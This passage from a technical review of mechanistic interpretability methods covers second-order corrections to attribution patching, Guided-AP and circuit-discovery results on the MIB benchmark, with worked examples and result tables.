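3. Run a second backward pass, starting from s. The gradient of s is Hδ. Multiply it by δ and halve the result.

For example, let M = a₁²a₂ and let the activation move from (1, 2) to (2, 3), so δ = (1, 1). The gradient is (2a₁a₂, a₁²), so s = 2a₁a₂ + a₁² = 5. The gradient of s is (2a₁ + 2a₂, 2a₁) = (6, 2), so δᵀHδ is 8 and the correction is 4. The corrected score is 9 and the exact effect is 10.

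The second backward pass has to go through both the forward pass and the first backward pass. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts found that a Hessian-vector product takes two to three times as long to compute as a gradient in JAX, and four to five times as long for transformers in PyTorch. That benchmark used derivatives with respect to the weights. For activations in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang report that attribution patching takes 0.8 seconds per prompt, or 2.2 seconds with the correction.

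### The reliability score and the multi-step version

The size of the correction relative to the original estimate serves as a warning. Zhang and Wang call this ratio the reliability score, although a high value means that the estimate is unreliable:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

At R = 0.3, their usual threshold, the correction would change the estimate by 30%.

A single correction still relies on derivatives at one point. The multi-step version divides the path from a to a + δ into K equal steps, computes the slope and the curvature at the start of each step, and adds up the estimated changes:

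Δ̂_K = Σₖ [ ∇M(aₖ) · δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ / (2K²) ], with aₖ = a + kδ/K and k = 0, …, K − 1

If the curvature changes along the path at a rate of at most L₃, a single step over the whole distance has an error of at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. With K equal steps, each covers ‖δ‖/K and has an error of at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K³). The K errors add up to at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²), so doubling the number of steps cuts the bound to a quarter.

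The function M(a) = 10·sigmoid(a) shows what the score and the correction can do, and how they fail.

| a | a′ | Exact effect | Attribution patching | R | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | −4.98 | −0.15 | 2.99 | −0.59 | −4.88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.22 | −1.18 | 0.06 | −1.25 | −1.23 |
| 0 | 6 | +4.98 | +15.00 | 0 | +15.00 | +5.08 |
| 2 | −6 | −8.78 | −8.40 | 3.05 | −33.99 | −9.07 |

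When the activation falls from 6 to 0, R is about 3, a clear warning that the score is unreliable. One step hardly improves the score, because at 6 the curvature is almost as small as the slope. Five steps reach the steep part of the curve and recover 98% of the effect.

R does not flag the error when the activation rises from 0 to 6. The estimate is three times too large, but the second-order term is zero because the curve is steepest at 0. Five steps would fix the estimate, but a researcher who corrects only the flagged components would miss this one. For the move from 2 to −6, R is about 3 even though the estimate is off by only 4%. One correction step makes that estimate much worse, predicting a fall of 34 for a function whose range is 10.

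In a real model, the score works as a rough screen. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if it was off by more than 50%. About 16% of the estimates were bad. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. The score is therefore useful for choosing which components to measure with exact patching, but a flag is weak evidence that a particular estimate is wrong.

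### Where the error comes from

The metric's response can curve because of the component itself, such as a neuron's activation function, or because of later attention softmaxes, normalisation and MLP layers. H captures both because it covers the whole path from the activation to the metric. Zhang and Wang found that this network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature at the component, and that local curvature poorly predicted which estimates were wrong. They conclude that most of the error comes from the downstream network. In Pythia-410M on IOI, reliability scores and errors were both largest in layers 11 to 15.

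This conclusion is hard to dispute for attention heads, because a head's output enters the residual stream through a linear map, so any nonlinearity must come later. The conclusion also explains why the attention correction in AtP\* can leave much of the error.

For neurons, their own measurements suggest that scoring after the activation function is more accurate than scoring before it and applying the one-step correction. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for neurons scored before the function and 4.3% for neurons scored after it, so the function must cause most of the difference. The correction still leaves an error of 11.7%. Scoring after the function, as Kramár and colleagues do, also takes no extra compute.

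Zhang and Wang tested AtP\* in a small experiment on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts. AtP\* reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while one correction step reduced it to 1.0%. However, they wrote their own version of AtP\*, and their description of its GradDrop step doesn't match the original, which blocks one layer at a time. They also list AtP\* as needing no more compute than plain attribution patching, although GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well AtP\* works as Kramár and colleagues designed it.

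### How much the correction helps

The main results are again errors for the five heads with the largest exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
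| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps removed more than four fifths of the error. In Pythia-410M, the error more than doubled with a single step. Zhang and Wang explain that the patch moves the activations too far for derivatives at the starting point to be useful, as in the sigmoid example that starts at 2. Shorter steps prevented the overshoot, but using more than ten brought almost no further improvement.

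On factual recall, the correction leaves large errors that are almost the same as those of integrated gradients computed separately for each head. In Gemma-2-2B, the error was 40.7% after five correction steps and 40.6% after ten steps of integrated gradients. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 32.1% and 32.0%. This agreement strengthens the suspicion that the reference patch measured a different intervention, perhaps by also changing activations at other token positions. If so, the remaining error is weak evidence of how well the correction works.

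The correction works better for the typical head than for the most important ones. In Gemma-2-2B, one step cut the median error over all heads from 7.4% to 0.8%, but the error for the five most important heads on factual recall fell only from 51.7% to 43.2%. The method also worked on more natural factual contrasts, in which "The Colosseum" replaced "The Eiffel Tower". The mean absolute error over all heads fell by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M.

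Overall rankings hardly changed, since attribution patching already ranked most heads well, but a small change can matter near the cut-off for a circuit. The duplicate-name head that attribution patching ranked 27th on IOI had a reliability score of 1.32, and one step moved it to 12th, closer to its true rank of 7th. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, five steps raised recall of the top five heads from 70% to 83%.

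### Is it cheaper than patching exactly?

In Zhang and Wang's tests on models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, one correction step took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. They estimate that integrated gradients on each head would take 25 GPU-days, roughly 20 to 250 times as much.

Their count of backward passes for the five-step version is hard to reconcile with this comparison. They count ten per head, as many as integrated gradients with ten steps, yet they report five-step results for Llama-3.1-8B and mark integrated gradients as infeasible there. An appendix suggests that this may be because they compute one Hessian-vector product with all components changed together and then split the result among the components.

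But a shared product includes interactions between activations, which can make individual scores less accurate. Suppose M = a₁a₂ and both activations go from 1 to 0. Patching either one alone changes M by −1, and attribution patching gets both effects exactly right. A shared product adds ½ to each score for the interaction between the two activations. The resulting scores of −½ add up to the joint effect of −1 but are wrong as estimates of Δ. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that even exact activation patching measures interaction effects along with the effect through the patched component. A shared product adds further interactions, which can be large. In Qwen3-8B on IOI, Zhang and colleagues found that the combined interactions of a head with the 1,151 others were typically 77 times as large as the head's own curvature term.

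The alternative is to compute a separate Hessian-vector product for each component, which avoids the interactions but makes the correction hard to justify. In theory, each product takes about as much compute as four forward passes, while an exact patch takes one and leaves no error. Zhang, Wang and Minxing Zheng measured an even larger gap in Qwen3-8B, where one product took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because they ran the patches in batches of 16 and the products one at a time.

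Zhang and Wang suggest saving compute by correcting only the components with a high reliability score. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, they estimate that this takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.6 for EAP and 5.8 for correcting every edge. But the reliability score contains δᵀHδ, so calculating it for every edge already gives the one-step correction for every edge. The 1.9-second estimate includes EAP and correcting the flagged 7% of edges, but not identifying those edges. Selection can save compute only if the flagged components then get additional steps or exact patches.

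Selective correction also reduces error much less than correcting every head. At a threshold of 0.3, it reduced the median error by 10% in Pythia-410M, 24% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30% in Gemma-2-2B, while correcting every head reduced the median error by 72% to 90%.

### Guided-AP on a single prompt

The obvious way to use exact patches is to run them on the components with the highest scores, as Kramár and colleagues did after ranking with AtP\*. This replaces some estimates with exact effects and leaves the rest unchanged. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed Guided-AP, which gets more information from each patch. An exact patch also shows the error in the original estimate, which can help correct the estimates for other components if their errors are similar.

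On a single prompt, the method uses 256 exact patches for the MLP neurons of one layer:

1. Score every neuron with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by absolute score into eight groups of equal size, pick eight at random from each group, and patch these 64 exactly.
3. Calculate the errors of the 64 scores and take the median.
4. Patch the 192 neurons with the highest absolute scores among the others.
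5. Add the median error to the score of every neuron that is still unpatched.

Using the median keeps outliers from distorting the correction. If five errors are −0.02, −0.01, −0.01, 0 and −0.90, the median is −0.01, which suits most of the neurons. The outlier pulls the mean to −0.19, which is far from every error. The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues used the median error of the highest-scoring neurons instead, the total error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on IOI in Gemma-2-9B.

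Guided-AP was compared with the simpler approach of spending the same time on exact patches of the highest-scoring neurons. The table gives the reduction in mean absolute error.

| Model | Neurons per layer | IOI | Factual recall | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17% | 18% | 14% |

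The gains hold up well in the 32-billion-parameter model, where 256 patches cover only 1% of the neurons in a layer, though the IOI result there is based on ten prompts. The gains were smaller, between 4% and 23%, when the researchers compared the same estimates with more precisely calculated logits. Repeating the exact patches at that precision mostly restored the gains, so rounding errors don't explain the benefit.

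However, there was little error to remove in absolute terms. The next table compares methods on 30 prompts in Gemma-2-9B by total absolute error, as a share of the total absolute effect, and by time per layer.

| Method | IOI: error | IOI: time | Factual recall: error | Factual recall: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 s | 1.83% | 0.3 s |
| Exact patches of the highest-scoring neurons | 1.29% | 2.6 s | 1.73% | 1.3 s |
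| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 s | 1.76% | 18.7 s |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 s | 1.76% | 169.2 s |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 s | 1.23% | 1.3 s |
| Exact patches of all 14,336 neurons | 0 | 125.2 s | 0 | 53.4 s |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons exactly. This is strong evidence against correcting neurons one at a time with Hessian-vector products, especially because the researchers who proposed the correction reported it.

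Guided-AP was the most accurate of the fast methods, but plain attribution patching was already within 2%. Both found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so Guided-AP adds little for a researcher who only wants to know which neurons to study. It is more useful when many small effects have to be accurate. On IOI, plain attribution patching needed 2,416 exact patches to get the average error below 1%, and took about eight times as long as Guided-AP. On subject–verb agreement, it needed only 32 exact patches to reach the same target and was faster than Guided-AP.

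Zhang and colleagues did not test this version on attention heads, where Zhang and Wang found the large errors on factual recall. It may work less well there because a layer has far fewer heads than neurons, and one shared shift can't correct a few large errors of different sizes.

### Learning from earlier prompts

Guided-AP can also learn which components attribution patching tends to score inaccurately on a particular task. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model and task, they made 1,600 exact measurements across 50 calibration prompts, starting with the highest-scoring heads on each prompt. They then tested two ways of using the errors on 100 new prompts.

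One use is to correct the estimate of a head's average effect over many prompts. The method averages the head's attribution patching scores on the new prompts, then adds the head's mean error from the calibration prompts. This requires no further exact patches. The table shows how the correction changed the error of the average effects.

| Model | IOI | Factual recall | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
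| Qwen3-8B | +5% | −75% | −19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +52% | −79% | −25% |

The improvement on factual recall was large, even though the calibration covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. The improvements on subject–verb agreement were not statistically significant. On IOI in Qwen2.5, the correction did real harm, probably because the researchers measured each head mainly on prompts where its score was high, and its error on those prompts may differ from its error on the rest.

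Subtracting an estimated error from an average makes it more accurate only if the estimate has the same sign as the true error and is less than twice as large. For example, if the true average error is 0.1 but the error estimated from high-scoring prompts is 0.3, the correction changes the error from 0.1 to −0.2. Choosing the calibration measurements at random would avoid the bias from using high-scoring prompts, but would use more of the measurements on heads that hardly matter.

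The other use is to decide which heads to patch exactly on each new prompt. Only the size of the error matters for this, not its sign. A head whose error is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half has a mean error of zero, which leaves no average error to correct, but it is still worth patching on every prompt. The method predicts the size of each head's error from its score and its past errors, then patches the heads with the largest predicted errors.

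This worked less reliably. With 16 exact patches per prompt and the compute for calibration spread over 10,000 prompts, it reduced the error on IOI in Qwen3-8B by 12% compared with patching the highest-scoring heads using the same total compute. It increased the error by 20% on factual recall in the same model and by 29% on IOI in Qwen2.5. In those two cases, the highest-scoring heads often had the largest errors anyway.

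Zhang and colleagues also tried learning from Hessian-vector products instead of exact patches. They gave each head's change a random sign so that interactions between heads tend to cancel when averaged over several products. With 128 exact patches per prompt, this reduced the error on factual recall by 31% in Qwen3-8B and 35% in Qwen2.5. For average effects on IOI in Qwen2.5, it reduced the error by 8%, whereas the correction from exact patches had increased it. A Hessian-vector product may thus be more useful for learning where errors occur than for correcting a single score.

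Calibration took between 6 and 18 minutes for each combination of model and task, so it is worthwhile only when the analysis covers many prompts. Where correcting average effects helped, calibration was projected to become worthwhile at between about 500 and 2,700 prompts. For choosing which heads to patch, the range was 1,900 to 24,000 prompts, with 16 patches per prompt. These projections are based on measured running times and the errors on 100 prompts, not on analyses of that length. Zhang and Nanda's search for IOI heads averaged over 500 prompts, and for a study of that size it would usually be better to skip calibration and patch more heads exactly.

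## Which methods find the most faithful circuits?

Learned masks lead the public leaderboard by a wide margin, but most of that lead seems to come from circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. EAP-IG is still among the best of the widely tested methods for finding circuits that behave like the full model. Exact patching of every edge does slightly better than EAP-IG on one small model and much worse on another.

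### From scores to a circuit

Attribution scores the edges, and a second step decides which to keep. The simplest rule keeps the k edges with the highest scores, but it may keep an edge into a head that has no outgoing edges in the circuit. To avoid this, Hanna and colleagues use a greedy procedure that starts at the output, adds the highest-scoring edges that lead into components already in the circuit, and finally removes anything left unconnected.

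The same scores can also produce very different circuits depending on whether edges are ranked by signed score or by absolute value. For circuits, researchers usually count a score as positive if the edge supports the right answer, which is the opposite of the sign Δ has for a patch into the original run. Ranking by signed score therefore puts edges that work against the right answer last, while ranking by absolute value can include them early.

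### How MIB scores a circuit

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, has four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object named in the prompt, and grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, each tested only on tasks where it gets at least 75% of answers right. A fifth model comes from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers, each trained to have a circuit that researchers specified in advance.

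For the four language models, MIB measures faithfulness at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges. Everything outside the circuit takes its values from the contrasting prompt. MIB summarises the curve of faithfulness against circuit size with two numbers. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

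Here are two invented curves with fewer sizes:

| Share of edges kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

We multiply the width of each interval by the average height of the curve over it. For method A:

CPR = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.07

CMD = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25

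Method B has a CPR of 0.94 and a CMD of 0.06. At every size, its circuit is at least as close to the full model as method A's, but method A has the higher CPR because its half-size circuit scores above the full model.

A circuit can overshoot because the logit difference has no upper limit. Suppose the difference is 3.5 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If a circuit leaves out the heads that lower the right name's logit and reaches 7, its faithfulness is 2. A CPR above 1 means that the circuits outperform the model on average. MIB encourages this by ranking edges by signed score for CPR, whereas it ranks them by absolute value for CMD. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, suggest using CPR to find what makes the model do well and CMD to explain everything it does, including unwanted behaviour.

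Both summaries give most of their weight to large circuits. The step from 50% to 100% alone covers half of the range of circuit sizes. A useless ranking, whose circuits have zero faithfulness until they include the whole model, still gets a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75.

### How the standard methods did

The table gives the results that Arad and colleagues list for the standard methods, and the original benchmark's results for exact edge patching. The means cover 11 combinations of model and task. The last column gives the probability that a random edge from the known circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it.

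| Method | Mean CPR | Mean CMD | CMD, IOI, GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | – | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP, with averages as replacement values | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 1.30 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
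| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.59 | – | – | – | – |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.89 | – | – | – | – |
| Exact edge patching | – | – | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs was best on average by both measures. Its advantage over plain EAP was tiny by CMD, and nearly all of it came from IOI in Qwen.

Circuits made of whole components scored poorly. In several settings their CPR was 0.26, about what a useless ranking gets, so they recovered almost nothing until they included more than half of the model. Part of the problem may be how MIB measures circuit size. It counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, and one first-layer head in GPT-2 small has 409. A circuit limited to 1% of the model's edges can contain only 324, too few to include that head.

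The results for exact edge patching are harder to explain. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it had the best CMD, and its CPR was 2.30 against 1.85 for EAP-IG. In Qwen, EAP-IG did much better, and on the known circuit exact patching did worse than a random order. Mueller and colleagues partly attribute this to smaller samples, since exact patching takes so much compute that they ran it on fewer prompts. Another likely cause is that patching one edge at a time misses joint effects.

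EAP-IG with blended inputs led on average but came last among the gradient methods on the model with a known circuit, which also gives some reason to doubt the overall ranking. This evidence is weak, because a single small model trained to contain a prescribed circuit may be unlike ordinary language models. However, it is the only part of the benchmark that compares circuits with a known answer.

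### Learned masks

Mueller and colleagues found that gradient attribution and learned masks did better than the other approaches they tried. A mask gives each edge a switch α between 0 and 1, and the receiving component gets

α × (sender's output) + (1 − α) × (sender's output on the contrasting prompt)

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of switches left on)

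The task loss rises when the masked model loses the behaviour. A larger λ produces a smaller circuit.

Training a mask handles joint effects better than scoring components separately, because many components are switched off at once during training. In the OR example, where either of two components is enough, patching each one separately gives both a score of zero. With a mask, once one is switched off, switching off the other would lose the answer. But only one is needed to preserve the answer, so the finished circuit may still omit a backup.

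Switches that are either on or off have no useful gradient, and methods differ in how they get around this. Uniform gradient sampling, which Li and Janson proposed, gives each edge a probability of being on. To adjust that probability, it needs the difference in loss between having the edge on and off, which is

L(α = 1) − L(α = 0) = ∫₀¹ ∂L/∂α dα

The method estimates the integral by setting switches to random values between 0 and 1 and running a backward pass. Integrated gradients relies on the same identity, but this method has some of the other edges on and some off, so the result reflects what an edge adds to a partly ablated network. Edge pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) draws its switches from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1 but still allows a gradient to pass.

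The memory is needed to give each receiver its own mixture of earlier outputs, while the switches themselves take almost none. In an ordinary run of GPT-2 small, all heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so there are only 25 different inputs at each token position. With a switch on every edge there are 445, one for each query, key and value channel, each MLP layer and the final output. Training also has to store these inputs for the backward pass.

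Training time for mask methods depends mainly on the number of steps. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of edges, but most mask methods need separate training for each circuit size. Arora and colleagues found that training two such methods at a range of sizes took about 50 times as much compute as their own method, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr).

MAttr avoids the repetition by learning one ranking for all sizes:

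1. Give each component a score s, starting at zero.
2. Pick a random budget k and a random prompt pair.
3. Find the constant c for which the switches α = sigmoid(s + c) add up to k.
4. Run the model with these switches and adjust the scores to improve the answer.
5. Repeat with a new budget.

If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −1, a budget of 1 gives switches of 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10. A budget of 2 gives 0.93, 0.65 and 0.41. Every switch rises with the budget and the order never changes, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones. The method has no λ to tune because k already sets the circuit size.

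MAttr is closely related to the gradient methods. Its first training step uses the same calculation as attribution patching, applied to a partly masked model. The first step of plain gradient descent, averaged over random budgets, gives a form of integrated gradients. MAttr's later steps differ from these methods because the switches then depend on what it has already learned about the other components.

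### The 2025 shared task

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to submit methods to MIB. Three teams submitted a total of eight methods to the circuit track. The next table compares their best entries with EAP-IG in the three settings that nearly all of them covered. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
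| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Average of EAP and both forms of EAP-IG | 2.11 / 0.02 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.07 |
| Edge pruning started from EAP-IG scores | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Better selection of edges | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / – |

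*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the entries that combine methods. On IOI, averaging the scores of three gradient methods gave a higher CPR than any of the three alone, which suggests that their errors partly cancel. Averaging didn't improve CPR on multiple choice, where two of the three methods were much weaker than the third. Edge pruning converged faster when it started from EAP-IG scores instead of from scratch, because the scores guide it towards a good circuit. Averaging all four methods gave the best or tied-best CPR of the entries in each setting, but it requires all the compute of learning a mask.

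Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how they picked edges. They first looked for edges with unreliable signs. Over ten resamples of the training data, 9.1% of the edges for IOI in GPT-2 small had a positive score in some and a negative one in others. They kept an edge only if the interval

mean ± 1.96 × (standard deviation) / √10

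lay entirely on one side of a threshold.

This filter is more lenient than it looks because it divides the standard deviation across resamples by √10, even though that standard deviation already estimates the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The division makes the interval about three times too narrow. For example, a mean of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives an interval from 0.008 to 0.032, so the edge passes a threshold of zero. Without the division, the interval runs from −0.019 to 0.059, and the edge fails.

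Even so, the filter improved CPR in all six validation settings, but its effect on CMD varied widely. On IOI, CMD fell from 0.056 to 0.035 in Gemma-2-2B but rose from 0.025 to 0.285 in Qwen. The filter may remove so many edges in Qwen that even large circuits lack necessary ones, though Nikankin and colleagues don't test this.

So for CMD they instead reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and chose the rest by absolute value. This prevents the circuit from filling up with edges that work against the right answer. The best share varies between models and tasks, so they had to tune it each time.

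They also replaced the greedy procedure with integer programming, a standard technique for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices. Let xₑ be 1 if the circuit includes edge e and 0 if not. The solver maximises

Σ score(e) × xₑ

while using at most k edges and giving every component in the circuit at least one edge in and one edge out, apart from the input and the final output. The greedy procedure can miss a strong edge that only a weak edge connects to the output. The solver considers both together.

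In early experiments, the solver found circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy procedure did, but they were hardly more faithful. On the test sets, the final combinations of these techniques improved CPR and CMD in four of six settings each, mostly by small amounts. The solver also becomes very slow for large models. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores themselves are the bottleneck, which seems right. But making each score more accurate may not be enough, because the solver sums the scores and the effects of separate edges aren't additive.

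The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from the input to the output. Path scoring can distinguish two routes that share an edge. However, GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁷ paths, even ignoring the separate query, key and value channels, so no method can score them all. Path scoring did well on IOI in GPT-2 small but badly in Qwen.

Arad and colleagues point out that the shared task did not compare running times. Many entries also covered only the smaller models, so the results don't show which method would be best for Llama.

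Small differences between published scores are not very reliable, so it is safest to compare scores within a single table. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, Nikankin and colleagues measured a CPR of 5.6 for EAP-IG with the greedy procedure, while Arad and colleagues list 3.2 for EAP-IG. Their test prompts and set-ups may differ, but this gap is far larger than any gain from better selection.

### The leaderboard since then

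By September 2026, MAttr applied to edges ranked first on the MIB leaderboard, which uses test data that entrants can't see. Its average CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, and its lead ranged from 46% to 343% across combinations of model and task.

An average of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the model does, because MAttr trains its scores to make the logit difference as large as possible. It finds a part of the network that is very good at the task, which is useful to know but doesn't explain how the whole model behaves.

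*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) checked how much of MAttr's lead depends on overshoot. It compared MAttr with its own method, JuntaLearner, on circuits of whole components, using MIB's public data. Its totals for 12 combinations of model and task give an average CMD of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. A useless ranking would get about 0.75. Most of MAttr's advantage in CPR came from area above a faithfulness of 1.

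Overshoot doesn't fully explain MAttr's advantage. MAttr still beat JuntaLearner on MIB when Vaidyanathan and colleagues capped faithfulness at 1 and gave more weight to small circuits. Arora and colleagues had themselves criticised CPR for rewarding overshoot and large circuits. They proposed a measure called compactness, based on how often a circuit favours the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. On this measure, MAttr beat or came close to integrated gradients, depending on the type of component, and it improved when training used small budgets more often. Two older mask methods, each trained at one fixed size, did worse on compactness than plain attribution patching.

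MAttr finds small circuits that get the answer right. To make them also match the strength of the model's preference, we could train the scores to reproduce the model's logit difference instead of maximising it. The published comparisons don't include that version.

### Circuits that the model needs

A circuit can be faithful without being necessary. If the model has backup components outside the circuit, it may keep its behaviour after we ablate the circuit. Conversely, ablating a circuit may destroy the behaviour only because the circuit contains general-purpose heads that many tasks rely on. MIB's measures don't detect either problem.

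Vaidyanathan and colleagues added measures of necessity and specificity. Necessity is the share of the behaviour lost when one patches the circuit and lets the rest of the model recompute. Specificity is this loss minus the average loss on the model's other tasks. If patching ten heads removes 90% of the model's IOI performance and an average of 30% on other tasks, the specificity is 0.6.

JuntaLearner trains for necessity:

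1. Draw random sets of heads, favouring those that have done well so far.
2. Patch each set and measure how much of the behaviour the model loses.
3. Raise the chances of heads whose inclusion increases the loss.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the sets shrink from 142 heads to 7. A large set can contain both a head and its backups, so patching the set reveals effects that patching one head would miss. The smaller sets then help identify which heads matter.

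The method can also hold some later heads at their original values so that they can't compensate for the patch. Without this, patching the main copying heads in the IOI circuit as a group had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backup heads. When later heads were held fixed some of the time, the effects were 1.16 and 0.60, which ranks the main heads first. But holding all the eligible later heads fixed made the rankings worse on all three measures in GPT-2 small and Llama, so the main benefit seems to come from patching heads in sets.

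The next table shows averages over five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three measures give extra weight to small circuits, and none rewards overshoot.

| Ranking of heads | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching, absolute | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
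| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP, absolute | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, absolute | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

Exact patching of single heads practically tied with JuntaLearner, even though it doesn't account for joint effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose JuntaLearner's settings by its scores on these same tasks, which probably raises its results a little. JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is speed on large models. On Llama, training JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes for the slowest task, while exact patching took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, however, exact patching was 2 to 8 times faster than JuntaLearner.

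Keeping the sign of the scores helped every method, and the gain was larger than the difference between some of the methods. With signed scores, EAP-IG did worse than plain EAP on all three measures, the reverse of their order on MIB. EAP-IG's circuits in Qwen3 were often as necessary as the best ones, but they had negative specificity on three of the five tasks, meaning that patching them hurt the other tasks more than the one under study. Its top heads also tended to be the same across tasks. Such circuits can still score high on faithfulness, because general-purpose heads do help perform the task.

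During training, MAttr patches everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself, as a necessity test does. This difference also helps explain why MAttr does relatively well on faithfulness and JuntaLearner on necessity.

### Limits of the test conditions

The type of ablation gives some methods a similar advantage. MIB tests every circuit by substituting values from the contrasting prompt, and the best-scoring methods use the same substitution to find their circuits. EAP did better with contrasting values (mean CMD of 0.08) than with averages (0.19). On the known circuit, however, averages did slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.73. Some of the apparent gain from contrasting values may therefore come from matching the test. Scoring both versions under both kinds of ablation would show how much.

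MIB's scope is also narrow. The largest model has 8 billion parameters, and every answer is a comparison between two tokens at the end of a prompt. MIB has no task like writing a proof or a program, where a model chooses thousands of tokens and each choice changes the prompt for the next. Some of its data sets are small. The multiple-choice task has 110 training prompts and 50 in each test set, so one unusual prompt can noticeably change a score. In Llama-3.1-8B, the CMD on this task was 0.14 for EAP-IG with blended inputs and 0.45 for Nikankin and colleagues' selection method, which also starts from EAP-IG scores.

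## What changes when the components are learned features?

Learned features let researchers divide each component's activity into contributions that add up exactly. To do this, they replace the model's MLP layers with an approximation and freeze its attention, so much of the error comes from differences between the altered model and the original instead of from the scores. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the model's own neurons may work nearly as well as learned features.

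### Why researchers looked for other units

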